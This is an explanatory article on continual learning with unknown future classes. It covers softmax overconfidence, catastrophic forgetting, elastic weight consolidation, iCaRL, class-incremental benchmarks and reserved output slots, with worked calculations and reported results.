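# Continual learning when future classes are unknown

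## What it means to know all the classes in advance

In machine learning, a classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, or classes. It learns from examples that people have already sorted, such as photographs labelled with the name of an animal or X-rays labelled with a diagnosis. The classes it can give as answers make up its label set. Usually somebody chooses the label set before training begins, and it stays the same for as long as the classifier is in use. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies models that keep learning from data that change over time. Much of the work in it concerns classifiers whose label set grows, so they must learn new classes and still recognise the old ones.

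Researchers mostly test continual learning classifiers on classes they picked beforehand, but outside the laboratory nobody has the full list. "Knowing all the classes in advance" also includes several kinds of knowledge, and a classifier can lack one of them while having the rest.

A garden camera uses software trained on photographs of cats and dogs, so its label set has two entries, "cat" and "dog". If a fox walks past, neither label is correct.

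### From a photograph to an answer

The software is a neural network with two parts. The feature extractor turns the photograph into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and training shapes it so that photographs of the same class end up with similar vectors. The output layer, the last layer of the network, then computes one score per class. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, write the feature vector as z and the weights that belong to class i as wᵢ, so that the score is the product wᵢ·z. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

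pᵢ = exp(wᵢ·z) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·z)

The class with the highest probability is the answer, and people commonly read that probability as the classifier's confidence.

Suppose the maker had also included rabbits, and the fox scores 4 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for rabbit. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so softmax gives dog 93.6 per cent, cat 4.7 and rabbit 1.7. If every score is lowered by ten, as though the fox were a far worse match for all three animals, the scores become −6, −9 and −10. The probabilities stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Three equal scores would give each class a third, and the software would still have to name one of the three. The formula has no term for "none of these". *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes softmax confidence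 as a relative score over the known label set, which ranks the known classes against one another without showing whether any of them is a good match.

The exponential also explains why the wrong answer so often comes with high confidence. Doubling the three original scores, to 8, 2 and 0, raises the confidence in dog from 93.6 to 99.7 per cent. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91 per cent. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. They proved, under a mild condition, that multiplying almost any input by a larger and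 larger number brings the confidence in some class close to 100 per cent. As they point out, the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded.

Softmax confidence is still useful for spotting a fox. Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that unfamiliar items tend to get lower confidence than items the classifier gets right. A common measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar item gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Pearce and colleagues report values from 75 to 99 per cent across datasets and network designs, and note that methods designed to detect unfamiliar items typically add only one to five percentage points. They find that softmax confidence fails mainly because the feature extractor gives the unfamiliar item a vector much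 like those of a known class.

Foxes and dogs are likely to overlap. Chen and colleagues tested this harder case on photographs of aircraft, with 50 types as known classes and another 50 as unknown. They took the unknown aircraft to which the classifier assigned a known type with at least 90 per cent confidence, and counted how many the system accepted as known. The share was 48 per cent with an older feature extractor and 87 per cent with a much stronger one, even though the acceptance threshold used with the stronger one was strict enough to reject nearly half of the known aircraft. The comparison is rough, because the system accepted and correctly named only a tenth of the known aircraft with the older extractor, against half with the newer one. Still, the results give little reason to expect that better features will solve the problem.

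### What happens when the camera learns foxes

Suppose the maker hears about the fox, gathers fox photographs, adds a set of fox weights to the output layer and continues training on the new photographs alone. The camera will soon recognise foxes, but it will also start to label cats and dogs as foxes. This is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of accuracy on earlier classes when a network trains on later ones. It happens because training changes the weights to reduce errors on the current data, and a network that labels everything "fox" makes no errors when all the data are foxes.

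van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, recount how long it took to see the size of the problem. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues supposed that forgetting might be mild, because the many small changes to the weights would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier learning. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff in 1990, showed that it was drastic even after a little training on new data. Lack of room in the network is not the cause, since the same network can learn both sets of data if training mixes them. Companies therefore tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together, and accept the bill.

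Researchers have looked for cheaper remedies, and three families of them recur throughout the literature.

- Penalties on changing weights. The method estimates how much each weight matters for the old classes, and training on the new ones then pays a price for altering the important weights. Elastic weight consolidation is the best-known example.
- Replay. Training mixes examples of the old classes, either stored or produced by a second network, with the new data. This lets the network compare foxes with cats during training, but storage limits or privacy rules can stand in the way.
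- Added network parts. The network grows a new part, or sets an existing part aside, for each new group of classes, and leaves the parts for older groups alone. Many such methods work only if something outside the network indicates which part to use.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a fourth family of methods, which alters the direction of each training step so that it interferes less with earlier learning. Some methods combine approaches. iCaRL, for instance, stores old examples for both replay and classification.

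### Two ways to set the test

How hard it is to avoid forgetting depends a great deal on what the classifier has to answer. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, use the example of a learner that first studies cats and dogs and later cows and horses. In task-incremental learning, the learner receives two things at test time: the photograph, and the information about which group the animal belongs to. It never has to tell a cat from a cow. In class-incremental learning it receives only the photograph and must choose among all four animals. (Their third type, domain-incremental learning, keeps the same classes and changes the circumstances, such as the lighting, so it adds nothing to the label set.)

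The difference between task-incremental and class-incremental learning is large on a toy problem in which a network learns the ten handwritten digits two at a time. Ordinary training with no remedy for forgetting ended at 84 per cent accuracy in the task-incremental version and 20 per cent in the class-incremental one, about what a network would score if it got only the last two digits right. When van de Ven and colleagues trained the network on all the digits at once, it reached 98 per cent in the class-incremental version. That version is hard because the network must separate a 1 from a 2 without ever having trained on both in the same batch of data.

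In both versions, the learner receives a data stream, a possibly endless sequence of portions of data. It can use the current portion freely, but it has no access to future portions, or to past ones except for what it has stored. A portion may hold thousands of photographs or a single one. Authors often use "streaming" only when items arrive one by one, and "online" for learners that see each training item only once, but definitions vary.

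### Four assumptions under one phrase

A researcher who runs the digit experiment knows all the classes in advance in every sense of the phrase. *Open Horizons* (2025) gives another example, ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small photographs. The collection's ten classes, from airplane to truck, were there from the start, and nobody will add more. For the garden camera, it helps to consider each sense of the phrase separately.

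1. The designer knows the number of classes. In the class-incremental experiments above, the network had ten output units, one per digit, before training had reached the third digit. The alternative is an "expanding head", which switches on only the units of the classes seen so far. van de Ven and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between the two options in their experiments. But an output layer with ten units and no means of growing has nowhere to put an eleventh class.

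2. New classes arrive with labels. Each fox photograph comes with the word "fox". Mazumder and Liu (2022), in *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems*, call it a key limitation of existing continual learning that the user supplies both the tasks and the training data. Research on streams often makes a similar assumption in another form. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, describe the standard test, in which the model predicts a label, then receives the true one, and only then gets the next item. That suits tomorrow's electricity price, which everyone will know the day after. No such correction reaches a camera in a garden.

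3. Someone announces the arrival of new classes. The learner gets a signal that training on cats and dogs has ended and training on foxes begins. van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, state outright that they assume clear boundaries of this kind during training. Most remedies for forgetting use the signal, according to *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization*, because it is the moment at which they change the training objective or the network. So-called task-free learning gives it up. Foxes might then make up one photograph in a hundred in March and one in five by June, with no date on which the fox period starts.

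4. Test items come only from classes already learned. This is the closed-world assumption. In the notation of Mazumder and Liu, the set of classes that can turn up in use lies wholly inside the set of classes seen in training. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the garden camera's case almost exactly: a model trained on cats and dogs implicitly assumes that the world contains no other classes. Without the assumption a model must classify the known classes correctly and also recognise when an item belongs to none of them, which is the task of novelty detection. Nobody can prepare for this by listing the unknown classes, because the list has no end.

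Although the label set grows in class-incremental learning, researchers usually keep the closed-world assumption that every test example belongs to a class the network has already trained on. For example, they might train a network on cats and dogs and test it on only those two classes, then add foxes to the test after the network has trained on foxes.

A method can drop any one of the four assumptions and keep the others. An expanding head removes the need to know the number of classes, but the new classes still arrive with labels and on schedule. Task-free training does not need announced boundaries, but its test items may still come only from learned classes. A classifier that can answer "unknown" drops the closed-world assumption, but its label set can stay fixed. One can also ask an algorithm to sort unlabelled photographs into new classes while telling it in advance that there are exactly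 three. The assumptions are not fully independent, however. If every item arrives with a label, the first photograph labelled "fox" reveals the new class, and only how long foxes will keep coming and in what proportion remain unannounced. One therefore learns little from a claim that a method handles "unknown classes" without knowing which of the four assumptions it drops.

### What a deployed system has to do

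An emerging class is one that first appears after the classifier has been put to use. Hou and colleagues observe that classical continual learning places nearly all learning in a dedicated training stage before deployment, so on that plan the fox simply comes too late. (Newer systems built on large language models learn after release as well, partly by writing to memory outside the network.) To deal with an emerging class on its own, the camera would need to carry out five steps:

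1. notice that the fox is neither a cat nor a dog;
2. collect enough photographs of foxes to learn from;
3. obtain a label from a person, or invent a provisional one such as "new animal 1";
4. extend the classifier, so that foxes become a possible answer;
5. keep recognising cats and dogs.

Mazumder and Liu illustrate a similar sequence with a robot that greets hotel guests. When it fails to recognise a guest, it asks his name, hears "David", takes a few pictures and trains on them so that it can greet him by name next time. Several of these steps are easy in the hotel. David supplies his own label, and he comes alone, so the robot can treat all the pictures as showing the same new person.

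The garden camera has neither advantage. Its unrecognised photographs may include foxes, badgers and the neighbour's child, and a person or a program must sort them before any can be used as training data. Some of the photographs should not lead to a new class. Mazumder and Liu point out that one-off anomalies are not worth learning, and a balloon that drifts past the lens once would be an example. They also want the system to judge, before it reacts, whether a novelty matters for its task and how harmful a wrong response would be.

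Surveys of open-world learning describe much the same sequence. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) presents it as a cycle of rejecting unknown data, discovering new concepts, learning them and adding them to existing knowledge. *OpenHAIV* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly studied detection, class discovery and incremental learning separately. This makes each part easier to study, but it can hide how an error in one step affects the next. If the camera classifies a fox as a dog with 93.6 per cent confidence, the photograph is not set aside as unknown, so even a perfect method for learning new classes cannot learn from it.

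## Benchmarks that split a finished dataset

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing methods. The usual benchmark for class-incremental learning starts from a complete, fully labelled dataset. The experimenter splits its classes into groups and trains the network on one group after another, as though each had only just arrived. The experimenter therefore knows every class beforehand, but whether a method needs that knowledge depends on how it works.

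### Split MNIST

MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, with roughly equal numbers of each digit. In Split MNIST, the toy problem from the previous section, a network learns the digits two at a time. Van de Ven and Tolias ran the following version.

1. The network trains on zeros and ones alone, in 2,000 steps of 128 images each. The pair has about 12,000 training images, so the network sees each of them some twenty times.
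2. The experimenter takes these images away and trains the network on twos and threes for another 2,000 steps.
3. Fours and fives, sixes and sevens, and eights and nines follow in the same way.
4. The experimenter tests the network on all ten digits. The network chooses within a given pair in the task-incremental version and among all ten in the class-incremental one.

*Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* notes that people do not always realise that split MNIST has more than one version. The scores of elastic weight consolidation show that a reader who misses this can badly misjudge a method.

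### Elastic weight consolidation

A large network can usually solve a task with many different settings of its weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, reasoned that some setting close to the solution of an old task A will probably also solve a new task B. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, ties every weight to its old value as if with a spring, and makes the spring stiffer for weights that matter more to task A. During training on task B, the network minimises

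L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. The number λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Fᵢ, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, measures how important the weight is for task A. It is the squared derivative of the logarithm of the network's output probability with respect to that weight, averaged over the data of task A.

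Suppose λ is 1 and training moves two weights by 0.5 each. If the first weight has an importance of 10, moving it adds 1.25 to the total. If the second has an importance of 0.1, moving it adds only 0.0125, so training can change the second weight almost freely.

The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. After both tasks, the log-probability of a setting of the weights is

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

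The middle term contains everything the network has learned from task A. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a bell curve centred on the old weights. The curve is narrow for weights with a large Fᵢ. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, which is why the penalty uses squared differences.

Their main test with images was permuted MNIST, in which each task shuffles the pixels of every image in its own fixed way. The network must relearn how to read the digits under each shuffle, but the labels are always the same ten digits. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier shuffles, while with elastic weight consolidation it learned many in a row with only a modest rise in errors. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less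 forgetting than with plain training, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

van de Ven and Tolias changed the question on permuted MNIST. When the network had to name both the digit and the shuffle, ten shuffles of ten digits made a hundred classes, and the accuracy of elastic weight consolidation fell from about 94 per cent to 25. The method had worked well as long as the label set stayed the same.

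### iCaRL

Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, in *iCaRL*, set out to build a method for a growing label set, and began by listing three properties that such a method must have:

- it can train on a stream in which examples of different classes occur at different times;
- at any moment it provides a competitive classifier for all the classes it has met so far;
- its computing and memory needs stay bounded, or grow very slowly with the number of classes.

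The last property rules out the obvious solution of keeping every image and retraining from scratch.

iCaRL keeps a fixed total of K stored images and divides them equally among the classes. With K at 2,000, each digit in split MNIST has 1,000 stored images after the first pair and 200 after the fifth. The method picks the images for a new class one by one, and each time takes the image that brings the average feature vector of the selection closest to the average of the whole class. Early picks therefore matter most. When the share per class shrinks, iCaRL deletes images from the end of the list.

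When new classes arrive, the network trains on the new images and the stored ones together. For the new classes it learns the correct labels. For the old classes it learns to reproduce the outputs it gave just before the update, a technique known as distillation. To classify an image x, iCaRL then ignores the output layer. It averages the feature vectors of the stored images of each class y to get a class mean μ_y, and answers with the class whose mean lies closest to the feature vector φ(x):

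y* = argmin_y ‖φ(x) − μ_y‖

The class means avoid a weakness of the output layer, whose weights for old classes no longer fit the features each time the feature extractor changes. iCaRL recomputes the means from the stored images with the current extractor, so they always fit. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. With two new classes per step, iCaRL's accuracy averaged 57.0 per cent over all steps, compared with 36.6 per cent when they kept the same training but classified with the output layer.

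### What 20 per cent means

van de Ven and Tolias ran both methods on split MNIST, twenty times each, and report these average accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Task-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, pair after pair | 87.19 | 19.90 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 98.64 | 20.01 |
| iCaRL, 2,000 stored images | – | 94.57 |
| Training on all digits so far at every step | 99.66 | 97.94 |

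iCaRL has no task-incremental score because its training procedure, as designed, fits only the class-incremental version.

Each pair of digits makes up about a fifth of the test. A network that gets every eight and nine right and everything else wrong scores 100 per cent on one pair and zero on the other four, for an average of 20 per cent. Random guessing among ten digits would give 10 per cent. A network that had kept only the zeros and ones would also average 20 per cent, but training favours the newest classes. When Rebuffi and colleagues applied plain training to CIFAR-100 in groups of ten classes, the network gave only labels from the last group.

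Elastic weight consolidation does no better, although van de Ven and Tolias searched a very wide range of values for the penalty strength λ and chose ones several orders of magnitude above the usual. They explain that two digits are so easy to tell apart that the network makes almost no errors by the end of training on each pair, which leaves the measured importances tiny. The strong penalty gave the method its 98.64 per cent accuracy in the task-incremental version, where several other studies had reported poor results, but made no difference in the class-incremental version.

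van de Ven and colleagues suggest that the penalty can preserve what the network learned about each pair, but cannot supply the missing comparison between a one and a two. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, describe the same problem as "inter-task confusion". Stored images solve it during training, and class means solve it at the moment of classification. The comparison in the table is uneven in this respect, since iCaRL may keep 2,000 images and elastic weight consolidation none. But the number of images matters less than one might think: van de Ven and Tolias found that replay with a single stored image per digit already beat all the weight penalties they tried.

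iCaRL's near-perfect score does not carry over to harder images. On CIFAR-100 in ten groups of ten, van de Ven and colleagues report 37.83 per cent for iCaRL in the class-incremental version, 8.24 for elastic weight consolidation and 7.71 for plain training. Training on all classes at once reached 49.78. Simple replay of the same number of stored images reached 37.57, so the class means added almost nothing there.

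### Where knowledge of future classes enters

The output layer is the most visible place. The ten units that van de Ven and colleagues created at the start were all active, which means that softmax could assign a probability to each. In the earlier study by van de Ven and Tolias, only the units of digits seen so far were active. The probability of class o is

p(o | x) = exp(z_o) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) if unit o is active, and 0 otherwise

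where z_o is the score of the class and the sum covers the active units only. Suppose that during training on the first pair, an image of a zero gets a score of 3 for "0", 1 for "1" and 0 for each of the other eight digits. Softmax over two active units gives "0" a probability of 88 per cent. Over all ten it gives 65, and training will try to close the gap partly by lowering the scores of eight digits that the network has never seen. The next section takes up the cost of reserving units in this way.

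van de Ven and colleagues had a theoretical reason for their choice, although it hardly affected the scores. The Bayesian argument for weight penalties describes one fixed model whose weights become better known over time, and it strictly holds only if all output units are active throughout.

One can also narrow softmax further, to the classes in the current group. Masana and colleagues compared this with softmax over all classes so far, using CIFAR-100 split into ten groups and no stored images. Final accuracy was 10.1 per cent with the narrower version and 7.9 per cent with the wider one, because the narrower version doesn't change the output weights of old classes when no examples of them are present. Neither version requires knowledge of later groups.

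Splitting 100 classes into ten groups of ten also requires knowing in advance that there are 100. In real use, there is no reason to expect classes to arrive in equal groups, and group size strongly affects the scores. Rebuffi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 classes per step. iCaRL's average accuracy rose from 57.0 per cent with the smallest steps to 68.6 with the largest, while a method that used distillation without stored images rose from 11.7 to 64.5. The gap between the two methods was about 45 points at two classes per step and about 4 at 50.

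The garden camera from the previous section has just photographed its first fox, so it needs a training step that adds only one class. Masana and colleagues leave such steps out of their comparison of thirteen methods because several of the methods compute softmax over only the newest group of classes. When that group has one class, softmax always gives it a probability of 1, so the error is zero and the network has nothing to learn from. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the performance of methods that adapt a pretrained network through small learned inputs, called prompts, also collapsed at one class per step.

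Network size can also depend on future classes. Van de Ven and colleagues included in their comparison a task-incremental method that trains a separate small network for each group of classes, and they divided a fixed number of weights equally among all the groups to come. On split MNIST, that meant five networks with layers of 100 units instead of one with layers of 400, which left no weights for a sixth pair of symbols.

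Researchers also have to choose some settings before training, such as λ or the size of each training step. To choose them, van de Ven and Tolias ran the whole sequence of pairs with many different values, measured the results on the test images of all five pairs and kept the best. They criticise this practice themselves, because a learner that may visit each pair only once, in order, could not do it. Masana and colleagues avoid it by choosing the settings again at each stage of the sequence, using that stage's data.

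Studies disagree about how much the foresight helps. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024) compares tuning at the end of the sequence with several realistic procedures, including one that uses only the first group of classes, and finds that all perform about equally well. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, found a larger problem when they tuned each method on one set of classes and tested it on another, in more than 8,000 experiments. FOSTER and MEMO, which were among the newest methods, did well on the 100 classes used for tuning from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but fell behind older methods on 100 new classes from the same collection. A method called DER stayed near the top.

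The two results are compatible, because looking ahead within a sequence may help little even if years of tuning on the same few datasets can favour methods that suit them. Even the remedy that Cha and Cho propose gives methods some advance information, because the tuning and test sequences have the same number of steps and classes per step.

Finally, the test includes only classes the model has already learned, a rule that Rebuffi and colleagues include in their protocol. If van de Ven and Tolias had tested their network on the full MNIST test set after the first pair of digits, four in five images would have shown unknown digits, and no classifier restricted to "0" and "1" could have scored above about 20 per cent. After the last pair, the dataset contains no unknown digits, so the closed-world assumption is true by construction.

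### Do the methods need the list?

Most methods do not require advance knowledge of future classes. Rebuffi and colleagues write that iCaRL can be used without knowing in advance "which and how many classes will occur". It adds a set of output weights whenever a new class appears, though a user who knows an upper limit on the number of classes can reserve the space beforehand. Memory still limits the number of classes, because iCaRL must store at least one image for each. Masana and colleagues define the problem for all the methods they compare using only the classes up to the current step.

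Elastic weight consolidation can also work with a growing output layer, whatever the strict Bayesian argument requires. Its penalty covers only the weights that existed at the end of the previous task. If the maker of the garden camera adds fox weights to the output layer, training can set these new weights freely because they have no old values. Methods that reserve space or divide a budget in advance need to know the number of classes, or at least an upper limit, but they are the exception among the methods described here.

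The other three assumptions from the previous section are harder to escape.

| Assumption | Elastic weight consolidation | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|
| The number of classes is known | Not needed in practice | Not needed |
| New classes arrive with labels | Needed to compute the error on the new task | Needed to sort images into classes and compute their means |
| Someone announces their arrival | Needed to know when to measure importance and fix the old values | Needed to know when to update the network and the stored images |
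| Test items come only from learned classes | Assumed: softmax always names a known class | Assumed: some class mean is always the nearest |

Announcement is the least firm of the three. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained a network on ten Atari games in random order and added a component that inferred which game was being played. Telling the system the true game improved its scores only modestly. But games differ far more obviously than foxes and dogs do, and the experiment did not add classes to a classifier.

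Most of the algorithms don't need the full label set beforehand, but the people who design and tune the experiments have it. These people label the data, signal when each new group of classes begins, and keep classes the algorithms haven't yet been trained on out of the test, and the algorithms rely on all three.

### Why the design persists

Korte and colleagues reviewed how benchmarks define their tasks and give three practical reasons for splitting a finished dataset: it takes few resources, other groups can reproduce it, and scores are comparable across papers. They add that much of what researchers reliably know about forgetting comes from such tests.

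A finished dataset also lets experimenters measure forgetting. They can test the network on every group after each step and record the results in a grid, where A(t, k) is the accuracy on group k after training on group t. The drop from A(k, k) to the final accuracy on group k measures how much the network has forgotten about that group. They can also train the same network on all the data at once. On split MNIST this gives 98 per cent accuracy, so a score of 20 per cent after training on the groups in sequence reflects forgetting rather than a network too weak for the task.

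The grid is easier to interpret in the task-incremental version. Masana and colleagues point out that accuracy on old classes falls in the class-incremental version even if the network forgets nothing, because each new group adds possible wrong answers. So they use average accuracy as their main measure.

Researchers still use this design. *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) places every class in exactly one group and runs all methods on the same fixed order. One of its datasets, TACRED, contains sentences labelled with a relation, such as the one between a person and a place. The fixed order always puts a person's city of residence before the countries of residence. The paper tracks how examples of earlier relations get classified as later, nearly identical ones, but a single order cannot show what would happen if the later relations came first.

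### Uneven steps, other orders and returning classes

*The Lie of the Average* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of class order. N classes divided into K groups of M each can form N!/(M!)^K different sequences. That is 113,400 for split MNIST and about 10^92 for 100 classes in ten groups, but researchers usually test three. Lai and colleagues tested all 90 possible sequences of six CIFAR-100 classes split into three pairs. With one method, accuracy differed by up to 20 per cent between the easiest and hardest sequences. Samples of three sequences tended to overstate the average accuracy and greatly understated the spread.

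One proposal is to test an easy, a hard and a random sequence. The hard sequence puts similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same group, so that consecutive groups have little in common. The easy one spreads similar classes over different groups. The experimenter builds both sequences by comparing the names of all the classes before training starts. This makes the test more informative, but even more dependent on the full label set.

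Korte and colleagues argue that the way training is divided into tasks affects the result. They trained a small network to imitate a second network whose weights drifted gradually along a fixed path, and divided the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks while keeping the total amount of training the same. The number of tasks changed which parts of the path the small network retained, and reversing the task order reversed the pattern. The experiment involved no classes, so it gives little indication of how large the effect is on CIFAR-100. The usual random split of CIFAR-100 doesn't control how similar the classes within a task are, and two papers that report results on "Split CIFAR-100" may have trained on different sequences. A pretrained network may also have already been trained on the supposedly new classes.

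Some variants use steps of unequal size. A common one for CIFAR-100 starts with 50 classes and adds the other 50 in ten steps of five. This resembles a product that launches with a large label set and adds to it slowly, and it lets the network learn a broad set of features before the first new class arrives. CLEAR, a benchmark of real-world photographs, divides its data by time period.

Classes can also return. Van de Ven and colleagues describe a general stream in which each item comes from group c with a probability that may change over time. In ordinary split MNIST, one pair of digits has probability 1 and the others 0, and the pair with probability 1 changes four times. If the probabilities change gradually, the boundaries between groups blur. If the probability of an old pair rises again, the network sees those digits again and gets some replay without storing anything. Such a stream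 can reproduce the slow increase in foxes on the camera, but the experimenter still has to list all the groups, including foxes, before the stream begins.

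## Output slots reserved for classes to come

The output layer of a network can have more units than there are classes to recognise. The maker of the garden camera could give it a hundred units, use two for cats and dogs, and keep 98 free for later classes. The label set could then grow without any change to the network's shape. Van de Ven and colleagues did this on a small scale with their ten digit units. Pernici, Bruni and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental Learning with Pre-allocated Fixed Classifiers*, reserved as many as 1,000 units and also fixed the weights of every unit before training began. Whether reserving units is a good idea depends on how training affects a unit before its class arrives, and on how the units share the feature space.

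### What training does to an empty slot

The usual error of a softmax classifier is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the score sⱼ of class j is

∂L/∂sⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ

where yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Training lowers a score when this number is positive and raises it when it is negative. No image carries the label of an unused slot, so its yⱼ is always 0 and every training image pushes its score down. The slot receives only negative examples. In the digit example of the previous section, each of the eight unseen digits had a probability of about 3 per cent, so the image of a zero pushes each of their scores down with a strength of 0.03.

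A reserved slot's score is the dot product wⱼ·z of its weights and the feature vector. If training can change the weights, it moves wⱼ away from the features of the known classes. If the weights are fixed, only the feature extractor can change, and it learns to keep the known classes' features away from the direction wⱼ. Pernici and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the direction is still free when the slot's class arrives.

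A reserved slot becomes a disadvantage when the new class resembles an old one. A fox looks much like a dog, so training on dogs has lowered the reserved fox slot's score for the features they share. Suppose a fox photograph scores 4 for dog and 1 for cat. A newly added fox slot with a score of 0 gives "fox" a probability of 1.7 per cent, and the error is 4.1. A reserved slot whose score has sunk to −3 gives less than 0.1 per cent, and the error is 7.0. Bellitto, Pennisi and colleagues describe the result as a peak in the error at the start of each new group of classes in *Effects of Auxiliary Knowledge on Continual Learning* (2022). They suspect that such peaks contribute to forgetting.

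### Placeholder classes

Bellitto and colleagues temporarily fill the empty slots with classes from an auxiliary collection. In split CIFAR-10, the ten classes arrive in five pairs, so eight slots are empty during the first pair. They assign eight auxiliary classes to these slots and train the network on both sets of images together.

1. They freeze the network and run the images of the new classes through it.
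2. For each new class, they average the scores of the placeholder slots.
3. The class takes over the slot with the highest average. If two classes have the same best slot, the one with the higher score gets it.
4. They remove the images of the replaced placeholders and continue training.

A new fox class might take over a slot that had learned to recognise wolves, and would then start with a high score instead of a very low one.

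Bellitto and colleagues added this to DER++, a replay method that also uses distillation. With 50 stored images, accuracy on split CIFAR-10 rose from 49.3 per cent to 52.7 with placeholders in fixed order, and to 56.3 when each new class was assigned its best-matching slot. With 200 stored images, the corresponding accuracies were 64.9, 69.9 and 70.9 per cent. With 5,120, the full method was slightly less accurate than DER++ alone. Training the network on the auxiliary images beforehand helped less than the placeholders when few images were stored, but slightly more with 500.

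The auxiliary images need storage too, and Bellitto and colleagues concede that the space would be better used to store more old images. They therefore also tried generating the auxiliary images with a second network, which kept most of the gain. The method also requires at least as many auxiliary classes as there are classes to come, which is a harder problem for an open label set. To keep the test fair, they chose auxiliary classes unrelated to the later ones, which again required the full list of later classes.

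### Ten, twenty and thirty unused units

Empty slots might also harm a network's performance on classes it has already learned. Bovenzi, Yang and colleagues (2021) noticed that the published code of iCaRL reserves output units in advance, and in *A First Look at Class Incremental Learning* they tested whether this mattered. Their task was to identify which of 40 Android apps produced a given internet connection. The network's input was the size, direction and timing of up to 100 packets per connection.

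One experiment added 10, 20 or 30 output units to a model that classified 10 apps, then trained it again on the same 10 apps with a target of zero for every new unit. There were no new apps to learn, so any loss of accuracy came from the extra units. Accuracy stayed the same with a softmax output layer, but fell with a sigmoid output layer and with classification by class means, the rule that iCaRL uses.

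The sigmoid function turns each score s into a number between 0 and 1 without regard to the other scores:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Bovenzi and colleagues attribute the difference to the normalisation in softmax, and a small calculation supports this. A new unit with a score of 0 has a sigmoid output of 0.5, and the gradient that lowers its score has the same magnitude. For thirty such units, the magnitudes add up to 15. Softmax probabilities sum to one, so the total for thirty unused units can never exceed 1, however many known classes there are.

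Class means do not use the output layer, so the harm must have come through the feature extractor, which iCaRL trains with sigmoid outputs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against class means in a network trained with softmax. It also covers only one dataset and a small network of about 200,000 weights. Bovenzi and colleagues concluded that one should use softmax and add exactly as many output units as each update requires.

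### The simplex frame

Pernici and colleagues reserved slots for a different reason. In an output layer that grows, the weight vectors of the old classes shift to make room for each new class. Three vectors might form an irregular triangle, which becomes an irregular quadrilateral when a fourth class arrives and a pentagon when a fifth does. The features of the old classes have to follow their vectors each time. Fixed weights prevent this movement, but someone has to choose them before the classes exist. Since nobody knows which future classes will resemble each other, the neutral choice is to place all the slots the same distance apart.

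A simplex frame does this with the largest possible distance. It consists of K vectors of length one, and the inner product of any two of them is

−1/(K−1)

Two such vectors point in opposite directions, three form angles of 120 degrees in a plane, and four point to the corners of a tetrahedron. No larger separation is possible. If every pair of vectors has the inner product c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)c. This cannot be negative, so c cannot be smaller than −1/(K−1). In a simplex frame the sum is zero, so each vector is determined by the others and K vectors need only K−1 dimensions. A feature space of d dimensions therefore has room for at most d+1 of them. With 512 features, for example, a network could reserve 513 slots.

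One can build a frame from K perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix U. Subtracting their average from each and stretching the results back to length one gives

E = √(K/(K−1)) · U(I − 11ᵀ/K)

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones.

Pernici and colleagues compared a fixed frame with a growing, trainable output layer. Both versions replayed stored images, which made up half of every training batch. The table gives average final accuracy over ten runs, in per cent.

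| Benchmark | Stored images | Growing layer | Fixed frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 100 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| Split MNIST | 1,100 | 96.3 | 96.9 |
| Permuted MNIST | 100 | 64.2 | 81.4 |
| Permuted MNIST | 1,100 | 93.5 | 94.6 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 1,400 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
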